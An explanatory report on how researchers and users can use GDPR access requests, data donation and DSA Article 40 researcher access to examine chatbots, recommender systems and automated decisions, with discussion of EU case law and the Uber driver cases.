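# Using data access rights to scrutinise AI systems from outside

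## The records an AI provider holds and the legal routes to them

Data access rights are legal rights to obtain records that an organisation holds. Two European Union laws provide most of the rights that outsiders can use to study an AI company's systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, lets people obtain the data that organisations hold about them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets rules for online services and lets researchers request data from the largest ones. Together they can help outsiders study chatbots, the recommender systems that choose what appears in a social media feed, automated decisions such as credit refusals, and the removal of content by platforms. The EU adopted both laws before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they sometimes apply awkwardly to chatbots.

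### Why testing the interface is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful advice to users in distress. The easiest method is to open an account, write the sort of messages a distressed person might write, and count the harmful replies. This is useful because the tester controls the wording and can repeat it, and a single dangerous reply proves that the system can produce one. But the resulting failure rate applies only to the tester's own messages, so it doesn't show how often real users received harmful advice.

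If *wᵢ* is the share of distressed users' real conversations that are of kind *i*, and *pᵢ* is the fraction of those in which the chatbot gives harmful advice, the rate the researcher wants is the sum of *wᵢpᵢ* over all kinds. A tester can estimate *pᵢ* for the kinds they think to test, but can't learn *wᵢ* from the interface. In an invented example, the chatbot fails in 1% of short conversations, where the user states the problem openly, and in 10% of long ones, where the problem emerges gradually. The overall rate is 1.9% if one distressed conversation in ten is long and 5.5% if half are, but the test results would be identical in both cases.

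Even the *pᵢ* are unreliable, because a fresh test account has no months of earlier conversation for the chatbot to draw on, and a company may be running experiments that give different users different versions of the product. Surveys don't supply the missing information either. An article in The Next Web cites the insurer AXA's 2026 mind health report as finding that as many as 60% of adults worldwide use chatbots for therapy. That seems high, and even if it is right, it doesn't measure the quality of the replies.

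AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the same limit in tests of the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. In September 2025, staff of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research and campaign group, searched for information about the German government and got several summaries naming Olaf Scholz as Chancellor, months after he had left office. In later tests, the summaries appeared less often for political searches, but the group could not tell whether Google was responding to a complaint or had some other reason. The group mainly wanted to know how many people still visit a website after searching and how many stop at the summary, which no number of test searches could show. Google has the records that would answer this, and AlgorithmWatch filed a legal request for them.

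A log ends with the conversation, so a researcher cannot learn from it what the user did afterwards.

### Four ways to ask

An access request is a person's request under Article 15 GDPR for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and for information on how it uses that data. The request goes to the controller, which is whoever decides how and why to process the data (Irish Data Protection Commission, *The Right of Access*). For ChatGPT users in Europe, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, notes that the person need not give a reason, so they can ask out of curiosity or to pass the answer to a researcher. Some services also let users download a data export, a file such as a full ChatGPT conversation history. Both routes provide data about one user, which is good evidence about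 a single case but almost none about how common that case is.

In data donation, participants obtain their own data exports and consent to share them with researchers, who can then study a sample rather than single cases. Each participant exercises their own legal right, so the researcher needs enough willing people but no approval from the company. The main weakness is selection bias, the error that arises when the people or records in a study differ from those left out. This bias could be severe for the question about distressed users. Someone who went through a crisis with a chatbot may have deleted the conversation or may not want a stranger to read it, and the researcher will not know how many such people are missing from the sample.

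Article 40 of the DSA gives rights directly to researchers, but only if the service is a very large online platform or search engine (VLOP or VLOSE) and the research concerns a systemic risk. A very large service is one that has at least 45 million average monthly EU users and that the European Commission has designated under the Act. Systemic risks are the broad harms in Article 34, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list as illegal content; damage to fundamental rights, civic discourse and elections, or public security; gender-based violence; and harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. A chatbot's advice to people in distress fits fairly easily under well-being.

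Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a designated service directly for publicly accessible data, meaning data visible on its interface. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives as examples a content library or an API of public posts (an API lets software fetch data in bulk). Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than the research needs. They do not need a university post, and staff of non-profit groups qualify. The route suits social media better than chatbots, since most of what people write to a chatbot is visible only to them.

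For internal data, Article 40(4) puts a public authority between the researcher and the company. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA, and the one where the platform is established makes the decision. It can approve the applicant as a vetted researcher, who must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing the results free of charge. It then sends the platform a reasoned request, the formal demand that the platform give specified data to that researcher. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, and AlgorithmWatch sent its request about Google that same week. Applicants can live anywhere, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, as long as the research is about risks in the EU. (A formal audit, the yearly examination by an appointed auditor under Article 37, is a separate procedure.)

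### What a provider may hold, and who can ask for it

The best guide to internal data is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules for Article 40(4) and lists examples of data researchers can request. Most of the examples seem written for social networks and online shops, and the list doesn't mention chatbot conversations, chatbot memory or safety flags. But the Commission describes the entries as current examples and expects them to change, so the absence of a type of data from the list doesn't rule out requesting it. A large AI provider may hold most of the following.

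- Conversations, meaning the user's messages and the system's replies. The user can get these through an access request or a data export, and can then donate them. A vetted researcher could apply for a large sample. The nearest entries on the Commission's list are interaction data and individual histories of what people saw and engaged with.
- Memory and inferred traits: facts that a chatbot carries over from one conversation to the next, and guesses about the user's age, say, or interests. These are data about a person, so that person can ask for them.
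- Safety flags, the marks that an automated filter puts on a conversation, for instance for signs of self-harm. Where the company links a flag to an account, the account holder can request it under Article 15. Flags across all users would be worth much more for the question about distress, and a vetted researcher is the one who could try for those.
- Moderation decisions. The affected user gets a statement of reasons, the notice a platform must give when it removes or restricts content, including whether it used automation. Anyone can search the DSA Transparency Database, where the Commission collects the moderation actions of online platforms in almost real time. Vetted researchers can go further and request archives of moderated content, or the changelogs of the moderation systems.
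- Ranking data, on how a system chose and ordered posts, search results or sources. A user can ask for the personal data behind their own recommendations. Comparing many users takes donated records or a reasoned request.
- Internal experiments, among them A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a feature to two groups of users and compares the results. The Commission's list names these outright. Only a vetted researcher has a realistic claim to them.
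- Aggregate figures, such as the number of flagged conversations in a month. They are not about any one person, so an access request does not reach them. Companies publish a few, and a vetted researcher can apply for others.

### Which AI services each route reaches

The GDPR covers by far the most organisations. Article 3 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) covers the activities of any controller's establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It also covers controllers with no establishment there if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Californian start-up that markets a free chatbot to a few thousand Europeans therefore has to answer access requests, and so does a bank that scores loan applications by algorithm. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, where the DSA does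 not yet apply automatically, according to PPC Land. Data donation has the same reach because it relies on the participants' own rights.

Article 40 covers only designated services. The European Commission's list of 24 July 2026 had 25 services, including Google Search, Bing, YouTube, TikTok and X, but no stand-alone chatbots.

That changed on 31 August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT to the very large search engines, and Reddit and Roblox to the very large platforms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives all three services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the additional duties. These include researcher access, so Article 40 requests for ChatGPT data have to wait until then. Access requests under the GDPR can be made sooner, because OpenAI's obligations under that law do not depend on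 designation.

The designation is based on user numbers that OpenAI reported. Search engines must publish their average monthly EU users at least once every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. ChatGPT search had passed the threshold long before the Commission acted. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* gave OpenAI's figure in October 2025 as 120.4 million. The figure at the time of designation was 159.1 million, an average over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

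All of these figures count users of ChatGPT's search feature, who are "only a slice" of its EU user base, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and classifies it as a search engine because it responds to queries, including by searching the web. It is still unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chat. This matters a good deal to anyone studying distressed users, who may never trigger a web search.

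Some AI features come under Article 40 through the service that hosts them. AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which is why AlgorithmWatch could ask about them. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside X. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 26 January, announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on the platform, including the spread of manipulated sexually explicit images. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the "switch to a Grok-based recommender system", as it said in a statement that appears in CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). If X has to assess these risks under the DSA, researchers have a strong argument that they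 can request data about them, although the investigation does not decide any particular request.

When an AI system is covered because it is part of a designated service, that coverage probably applies only within the service. The Commission had designated 28 services by 31 August 2026, but not Google's separate Gemini app, Anthropic's Claude, or Grok as a product apart from X. Outsiders can study conversations on those three products only through access requests and donated data.

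The table below matches six research questions to the route most likely to answer each.

| Research question | Most likely route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What has a chatbot stored or inferred about one user? | Access request to the provider | The answer covers that user only |
| Why did an automated system refuse a person's loan? | Access request to the lender | The lender may resist explaining its method |
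| How do a chatbot's replies to the same person change over months? | Data donation | Selection bias |
| How often do public posts on X contain sexualised images that Grok made of real people? | Request for publicly accessible data | Private use of Grok stays out of sight |
| How often does ChatGPT give harmful advice to distressed users? | Request for internal data, from January 2027 | Ordinary chat may fall outside the designation, which would leave data donation |
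| How many people visit a website after seeing a Google AI Overview? | Request for internal data, through Google Search | The Irish coordinator has to approve the request |

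## Asking a provider for one person's data

Suppose a ChatGPT user in France wants to know whether OpenAI has guessed their age, and whether an automated filter has flagged any of their conversations for signs of self-harm. An access request for these records is normally free and doesn't need a lawyer. It takes some care, though, because a provider can easily send a large file that leaves out the records the user wanted.

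### Making the request

The user first has to find the controller, which the privacy policy should name. For ChatGPT, it is OpenAI Ireland Limited. If the user has a company account, the controller is probably the employer, and the request should go to the employer instead.

The provider then needs to confirm who is asking before it sends out months of private conversations. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, it can ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts. According to OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, users need access to the email inbox or phone number on their account and may have to verify that the account is theirs. Writing from the email address on the account should make verification easier.

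OpenAI offers two ways to request personal data. A signed-in user can press an export button in the settings. The file can take up to 7 days to arrive, and the download link expires after 24 hours. The button works for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and some university accounts, but not for Business or Enterprise. The other way is the Privacy Portal, an online form that also works for people who can't sign in.

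OpenAI describes the contents of the export file only as chat history and "other relevant account data", which is too vague to show whether an estimated age is in it. The export is quick and worth getting first. But anyone who wants more than their conversations should also send a written request that lists the records by name. For a chatbot, the list could include:

- any age or age range that the provider has estimated, with the date and what the provider used it for;
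- everything in the chatbot's memory, including entries that don't appear in the settings;
- safety flags on the account or on single conversations, with the category, the date and any action that followed;
- human review, meaning whether an employee or contractor read any of the conversations, and any notes they made;
- recipients, by name if possible (Article 15 also mentions "categories of recipients", and a provider may prefer to answer with those);
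- the source of any data that the user did not supply.

The privacy policy is a good place to find more items to ask for. In *Human-GDPR Interaction*, Bowyer, Holt and colleagues (2022) read each company's policy before writing to it, then asked for every kind of data the company said it collected. This makes gaps in the reply much easier to spot.

The provider must answer within one month of receiving the request. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The answer to a request that arrives on 10 January is due by 10 February, or by 10 April with an extension. If the provider refuses the request, it must give its reasons and mention the right to complain, also within the first month.

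When the reply comes, the user can mark each item on the list as received, explained or missing. A missing item isn't necessarily a breach, because a privacy policy covers every user and feature, and the provider may never have collected that item about this person. It is still worth asking about, since "we hold no age estimate for your account" would be more useful than silence.

If the provider's response is still inadequate, the user can complain to a data protection authority, usually the one where they live or work. OpenAI established its Irish company on 15 February 2024, which made the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead authority for cross-border complaints, according to the law firm William Fry. The French user can complain to the French authority, but the Irish one will normally lead the case. The user can also go to court.

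### What four chatbots' exports contain

The best comparison of exports is a by-product of a study of how chatbots search the web, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 613 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants. These participants requested their exports from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek and donated them. The researchers then converted the four formats into one, leaving a field blank where an export lacked it. The table shows what they could recover.

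| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of donors | 310 | 102 | 100 | 101 |
| User's messages and chatbot's replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Queries that the chatbot sent to a search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Addresses of pages that the search returned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses of pages that the reply cited | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only pages from the search results |
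| Which model wrote the reply | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The gap in DeepSeek's export matters to a user who is worried about privacy. They can see which pages came back but not the search queries the chatbot sent, which might have included details from their conversation. DeepSeek must have generated those queries, but the export alone doesn't show whether it deleted them or kept them and left them out. The user could ask DeepSeek in a written request.

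Claude is marked "unclear" because Amani and colleagues break down their citation figures by model for the other three chatbots but leave Claude's entry blank, without giving a reason. Perhaps the export doesn't record the model, which would make it harder to tell whether a change in Claude's behaviour came from a new model.

More is known about ChatGPT's export than about the others. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory based on 80 people's exports, lists the time of each message, the model and the status of the reply among the export's contents. Separate files cover conversations the user shared with others and replies they rated. The researchers studied memory using the conversation files, so an ordinary export seems to reveal at least part of what ChatGPT has remembered.

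Neither study mentions estimated ages, safety flags or human review among the contents of the exports. The researchers were looking for other things, so the exports may still include this information, but the French user would be unwise to rely on the export button for it. The button seems to work well enough for plain conversation histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of such histories from 300 people, who followed detailed instructions for requesting them.

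### How well organisations comply

There is much less evidence on how chatbot providers answer detailed written requests, so the best guide is how other companies have behaved. *GDPR Transparency as a Research Method* (2019), a working paper from the University of Amsterdam, proposed using people's data rights for investigative research, for instance to uncover discrimination. *Data subject rights as a research methodology* (Habu and Henderson, 2023) reviewed 32 academic studies that had collected data this way, most often through the right of access. Most of these studies set out to measure compliance with the rights themselves, so together they are better evidence of whether companies answer requests than of what companies' systems do to people.

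Bowyer and colleagues followed ten people through the whole process of requesting their data between December 2019 and April 2020. Each participant chose four or five companies, read their privacy policies with a researcher, sent requests from a template and later went through the replies in an interview. They made 41 requests to 28 organisations, including Google, Facebook, Tesco and Spotify, and withdrew one. Of the remaining 40, eight produced no data and 32 produced some, though for ten of those 32 the company only directed the participant to a public download tool. The participants judged all 32 replies incomplete. In 62% of cases, the reply lacked data that the company said in its privacy policy it collected.

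The researchers sorted the data into five types, and the results differed a lot between them. The chatbot examples in the table were added for this report to show what each type would mean for a chatbot. The percentages are shares of the cases in which a participant gave a judgement.

| Type of data | Example for a chatbot | Company returned some | Participant judged it complete |
|---|---|---|---|
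| Volunteered by the user | Messages, uploaded files | 53% | 55% |
| Observed during use | Devices, log-in times | 33% | 20% |
| Derived by analysis | Estimated age, safety flags | 39% | 11% |
| Acquired from others | Data bought from another firm | 49% | 19% |
| Metadata on how the company handled the data | Recipients, human review | 4% | 0% |

Companies were best at returning data that people had given them. Seven participants had hoped to learn what companies inferred about them, and in 73% of those cases they felt they had learned nothing about this. This is discouraging for our French user, who mostly wants derived data.

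The exact percentages probably don't apply to a chatbot provider in 2026. The researchers recruited a tiny sample through their connections at Newcastle University, and none of the companies was a chatbot provider. Participants also had to judge whether the data was complete without knowing what the company held. But they had coaching and a tested template, and several doubted they would have got as far without help, so an ordinary user might do worse.

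People requesting their data generally don't know what a company holds, so they can't easily tell whether its reply is complete. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) partly gets around this by comparing exports from November 2018 and November 2023 for two people's long-used accounts at Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp. If a file first appears in the later export but contains data from before the earlier one, the company probably had that data in 2018 and didn't send it. Amazon's 2023 export had 44 such files, some with data going back to 2012, and Apple's had a few. Pöhn and Gruschka concluded that both companies' 2018 replies were incomplete.

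None of the seven services met all of the requirements that Pöhn and Gruschka checked. WhatsApp came closest, but its export left out battery level and signal strength, which its privacy policy lists. Microsoft did worst. Its emailed authentication codes never arrived, only one of the two users got a reply, and that reply lacked basic account data. LinkedIn's export did include inferences about gender and date of birth. Amazon's shopping profile listed both users as "female", although one is a man.

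Two accounts are enough to show that a company left something out, but not how often it does so. The method would suit chatbots well. A user could save an export now, request another in a year, and check whether data from before the first export appears in parts of the second that the first didn't have.

### Whether the right reaches what a model says about a person

Personal data can appear in a chatbot's output as well as in stored records, and it can concern people who have never used the chatbot. In April 2024, Verdict reports, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint against OpenAI. The group had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the birthday of noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to CPO Magazine, the chatbot gave various wrong dates and never indicated that it had no clear source.

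A month later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a report from the ChatGPT taskforce it set up in 2023. Its main criticism, quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024), was that OpenAI's efforts to be open about the chatbot's limits helped people avoid misreading its output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", the rule that personal data must be accurate. These were preliminary views on investigations up to February 2024, as William Fry points out, and the models have changed a great deal since. The report is still interesting because the authorities treated a chatbot's output as covered by the GDPR's accuracy rule, though they did not decide whether a person can demand a copy of it. No regulator appears to have published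 a final decision on noyb's complaint.

If ChatGPT says something false about a user in that user's own conversation, the user can get the statement fairly easily, because it is in the log like any other message. If it says something about Schrems in a stranger's conversation, OpenAI may hold a record containing his data. But OpenAI would have to search other people's chats to find it, and under Article 15(4) the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. A provider could in principle also search the web pages in its training data for a name, although a common name would produce many false matches.

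It is much harder to say whether the right of access covers an answer that the model would give if someone asked. The model has no file on Max Schrems for an employee to open. It consists of numerical weights, and it generates a date when a user asks for his birthday. One view is that the answer is still personal data, because a company shouldn't be able to escape the law by storing facts in an unusual form. That seems fairly convincing when a model gives the same answer every time. It is less convincing for Schrems's birthday, because the wrong dates look like guesses made on the spot, and it is odd to ask for a copy of a guess before the model has generated it.

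Until a court or regulator settles this, a person can only count on getting stored records. To find out what a model outputs about them, they are better off prompting it many times, in new conversations and with different wordings, and saving the dated replies. The access request is useful for what those tests can't show, such as whether the provider's training data includes pages about them, where the provider got those pages, and whether it uses a filter to block their name.

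### When a provider can refuse

Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, a controller can refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The law gives repeated requests as an example, so someone who wants to compare exports over time should space out their requests. The controller has to prove that a request is excessive. It can also withhold material to protect other people or its trade secrets, but it should normally remove parts of the reply rather than refuse the whole request.

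Even a first request can now count as excessive. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026) describes the case. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and sent an access request thirteen days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to companies' newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He said his request was legitimate and asked for at least €1,000.

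In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), decided on 19 March, the Court of Justice of the EU set a demanding test for treating an access request as abusive. The controller must show that the person had some purpose other than learning how their data was processed and checking that the processing was lawful. It must also show an abusive intention, such as "artificially creating the conditions laid down for obtaining an advantage" from the GDPR. Evidence can include a public record of many requests followed by compensation claims, the circumstances in which the person handed over the data, and how soon the request followed. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether this man's request was abusive. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, companies will find the test difficult to meet in practice.

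Most research requests should pass this test easily. A user who wants to know whether OpenAI has flagged their conversations is using the right for what the Court describes as its proper purpose. A linguist who asks for their own chat history to study slang fits that purpose less well, but isn't trying to extract any advantage from the GDPR, so a provider would struggle to show abuse. Test accounts are probably the riskiest design, because a researcher who opens a new account, enters some details and files a request two weeks later looks a bit like the man in the case. Researchers can reduce the risk by using accounts that people really use, keeping a record of the study's purpose, and not attaching demands for money.

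People who suffer damage because a company wrongly denied them access can still claim compensation. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that loss of control over one's data can count as damage, but claimants must prove that they suffered it and that their own conduct wasn't the main cause.

### The proposal to narrow the right

The rules on refusal may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. Under the proposal, a controller could refuse a request or charge for it when a person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the controller would still have to prove the abuse, but only to a "reasonable level". A separate amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since July 2026, does not change the right of access.

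A lot depends on what counts as "abuse". If it requires bad intent, the proposal is close to the Brillen Rottler ruling, apart from the lower standard of proof. If any purpose other than data protection is enough, requests made for research or journalism could also count as abuse. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the proposal the second way and warns that it would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and profiling. In their opinion on the package, as summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but said it should depend on abusive intention, since the GDPR also protects other rights and freedoms.

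Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute tried to predict the change's effects by applying it to four past workplace disputes. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes one in which six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber to disclose some of the data and explain certain automated decisions. Under the new wording, Uber could have argued that the drivers were seeking evidence for an employment dispute rather than protecting their data. This is a prediction from a trade union body, and a court might well have rejected the argument. But even a weak argument can delay a driver, or a researcher with a two-year grant, by months.

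National governments have disagreed about when controllers may refuse a request. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from June, records that some wanted to allow refusal if a controller had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive. The Council's presidency, which chairs the talks, objected that this would not match the Court's case law and would lead to more disputes, but still put the wording to the governments. They agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

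White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has its own position. Turki reports that Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November. To produce its *Ranking* of members of Parliament by their stance on privacy, noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, so the text could still change a good deal.

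For now, the existing law and the Brillen Rottler test apply. If the broad version passed, people could probably still use the export button, because providers don't ask why they press it. Written requests would be affected more, because a provider that received 200 letters in the same wording, all asking for safety flags and estimated ages, could guess that they were part of a study and refuse them all.

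## Asking how an automated decision was made

A copy of a person's data doesn't explain what a company did with it. A bank could send a refused applicant every figure it holds on them, and the applicant might still not know why it turned them down. For some automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences of the processing. They can ask for this in an ordinary access request, subject to the usual deadlines and grounds for refusal.

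### Which decisions count

The right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads Article 22 as having three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rely solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

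A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Companies therefore have good reasons to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to them. They can say that an employee or another company made the final decision.

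The CJEU rejected the second argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, based on how similar people have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data, and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but claimed that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

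The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU also pointed out that if only the bank made a decision, as SCHUFA argued, applicants would have no way to get the score explained, because SCHUFA could explain it but wouldn't have to, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

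The ruling is important for companies that sell AI-based scores of job applicants or tenants, since they are in much the same position as SCHUFA. But whether it applies depends on how heavily the client relies on the score, which the applicant rarely knows. If an employer claims the score was one factor among ten, the applicant will find it hard to show otherwise without the employer's records. MediaLaws explains in *The Schufa ruling* that even in OQ's case, the German court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role.

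### What the company has to explain

Even when Article 22 applies, the company and the applicant can disagree about how much the company must explain. This was the main issue in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, despite the refusal, implied very good credit.

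In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained itself properly. The agency sent CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, and the new court asked an expert what information CK needed. The expert listed the personal data behind the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its explanation was true.

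The CJEU required a simpler explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. But a company can't refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complicated. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

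In an invented example, an applicant scores 580 and needs 600. The agency tells her that she would have scored 610 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one, and that a higher income would have made no difference. She now knows which record to check, but not whether the agency is telling the truth or whether time at an address predicts repayment at all. If a model uses hundreds of inputs, many changes would change the result, so the agency can choose which ones to mention. An explanation that includes her address and leaves out her age could be accurate and still misleading.

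A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The procedure also helps with checking the explanation, because a judge can compare it with the formula even if the applicant never sees the formula. But somebody has to bring the case first, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in 2019.

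### What the Uber and Ola drivers found out

The longest-running attempt to use these rights against algorithmic management is a group of cases that drivers, mostly from the UK, brought in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that the former Uber driver James Farrar set up to help workers obtain their data.

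The drivers won only a little at first. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court told Uber to provide anonymised individual ratings instead of a rolling average, according to LatestLaws. It accepted that Uber's staff were meaningfully involved in suspending accounts, and it rejected requests for fuller information on prices and on notes in drivers' profiles because the drivers hadn't specified what was missing. *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry* reports that Jill Toh, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected that drivers needed access precisely because they didn't know what data Uber had captured. She seems right, since only Uber could list what was missing. The drivers did better against Ola, whose automatic deductions from their earnings counted as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*,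 a statement from the drivers' union, the ADCU.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a very different view in three judgments on 4 April 2023. The table draws on case summaries from WageIndicator (*April 2023*) and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights including by unfair automated decisions*), and on a report in the trade publication TaxiPoint.

| Case | What the drivers asked about | What the court ordered |
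|---|---|---|
| Six drivers against Uber | How Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates average ratings | Access to their data in a usable electronic form within one month, and an explanation of the automated decisions |
| Four drivers against Uber | Why Uber accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts | The personal data behind the deactivations, and an explanation of the automated decisions |
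| Drivers against Ola | The "fraud probability score", the "earnings profile" and how Ola allocates trips | Access to their data, and information on how Ola uses the scores and profiles |

In the deactivation case, Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator, the court found that Uber hadn't shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The ruling is a useful precedent for anyone who receives a decision signed by an employee, because it means a company has to provide evidence that its human review is more than symbolic.

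The court also required the companies to disclose the factors in each decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments. The explanation had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would harm their trade secrets, but the court held that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary when they could disclose part of the information.

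Six months later, the Amsterdam District Court examined what Uber had told three of the drivers about the automated flags on their accounts. It had told two of them nothing about the flags, according to *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023). By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, charged at €4,000 a day. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business and revenue model. Uber replied that specially trained staff had reviewed the drivers' accounts after the flags.

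The third driver did get an explanation. An automated rule had flagged him for collecting an unusual number of cancellation fees in a short time. The rule was based on how many cancelled rides had earned him a fee, how many rides he had performed, and the ratio of cancelled to performed rides in a given period. He wanted to know the limit, but the judge agreed with Uber that disclosing it would make it "childishly easy" to cheat while staying just below it.

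So the driver learned the inputs to one rule, but not the limit he had apparently crossed. He could at least check Uber's count of his rides, or explain why so many passengers had cancelled. The court didn't consider whether he had committed fraud. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a driver in his position could ask whether he would still have been flagged with five fewer cancellations. The answer would reveal something about the limit, so Uber would probably resist giving it too.

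The Dutch data protection authority has since gone much further than the drivers could on their own. It started from complaints by 171 French drivers, which the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme submitted to the French authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch authority's finding that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

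The fine, dated 17 August 2026, would be the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says that its policies include human review, and it has appealed. The findings took six years, but if they survive the appeal, they will be far better evidence of a general practice than the three drivers' letters, because the regulator had the power to investigate the company itself.

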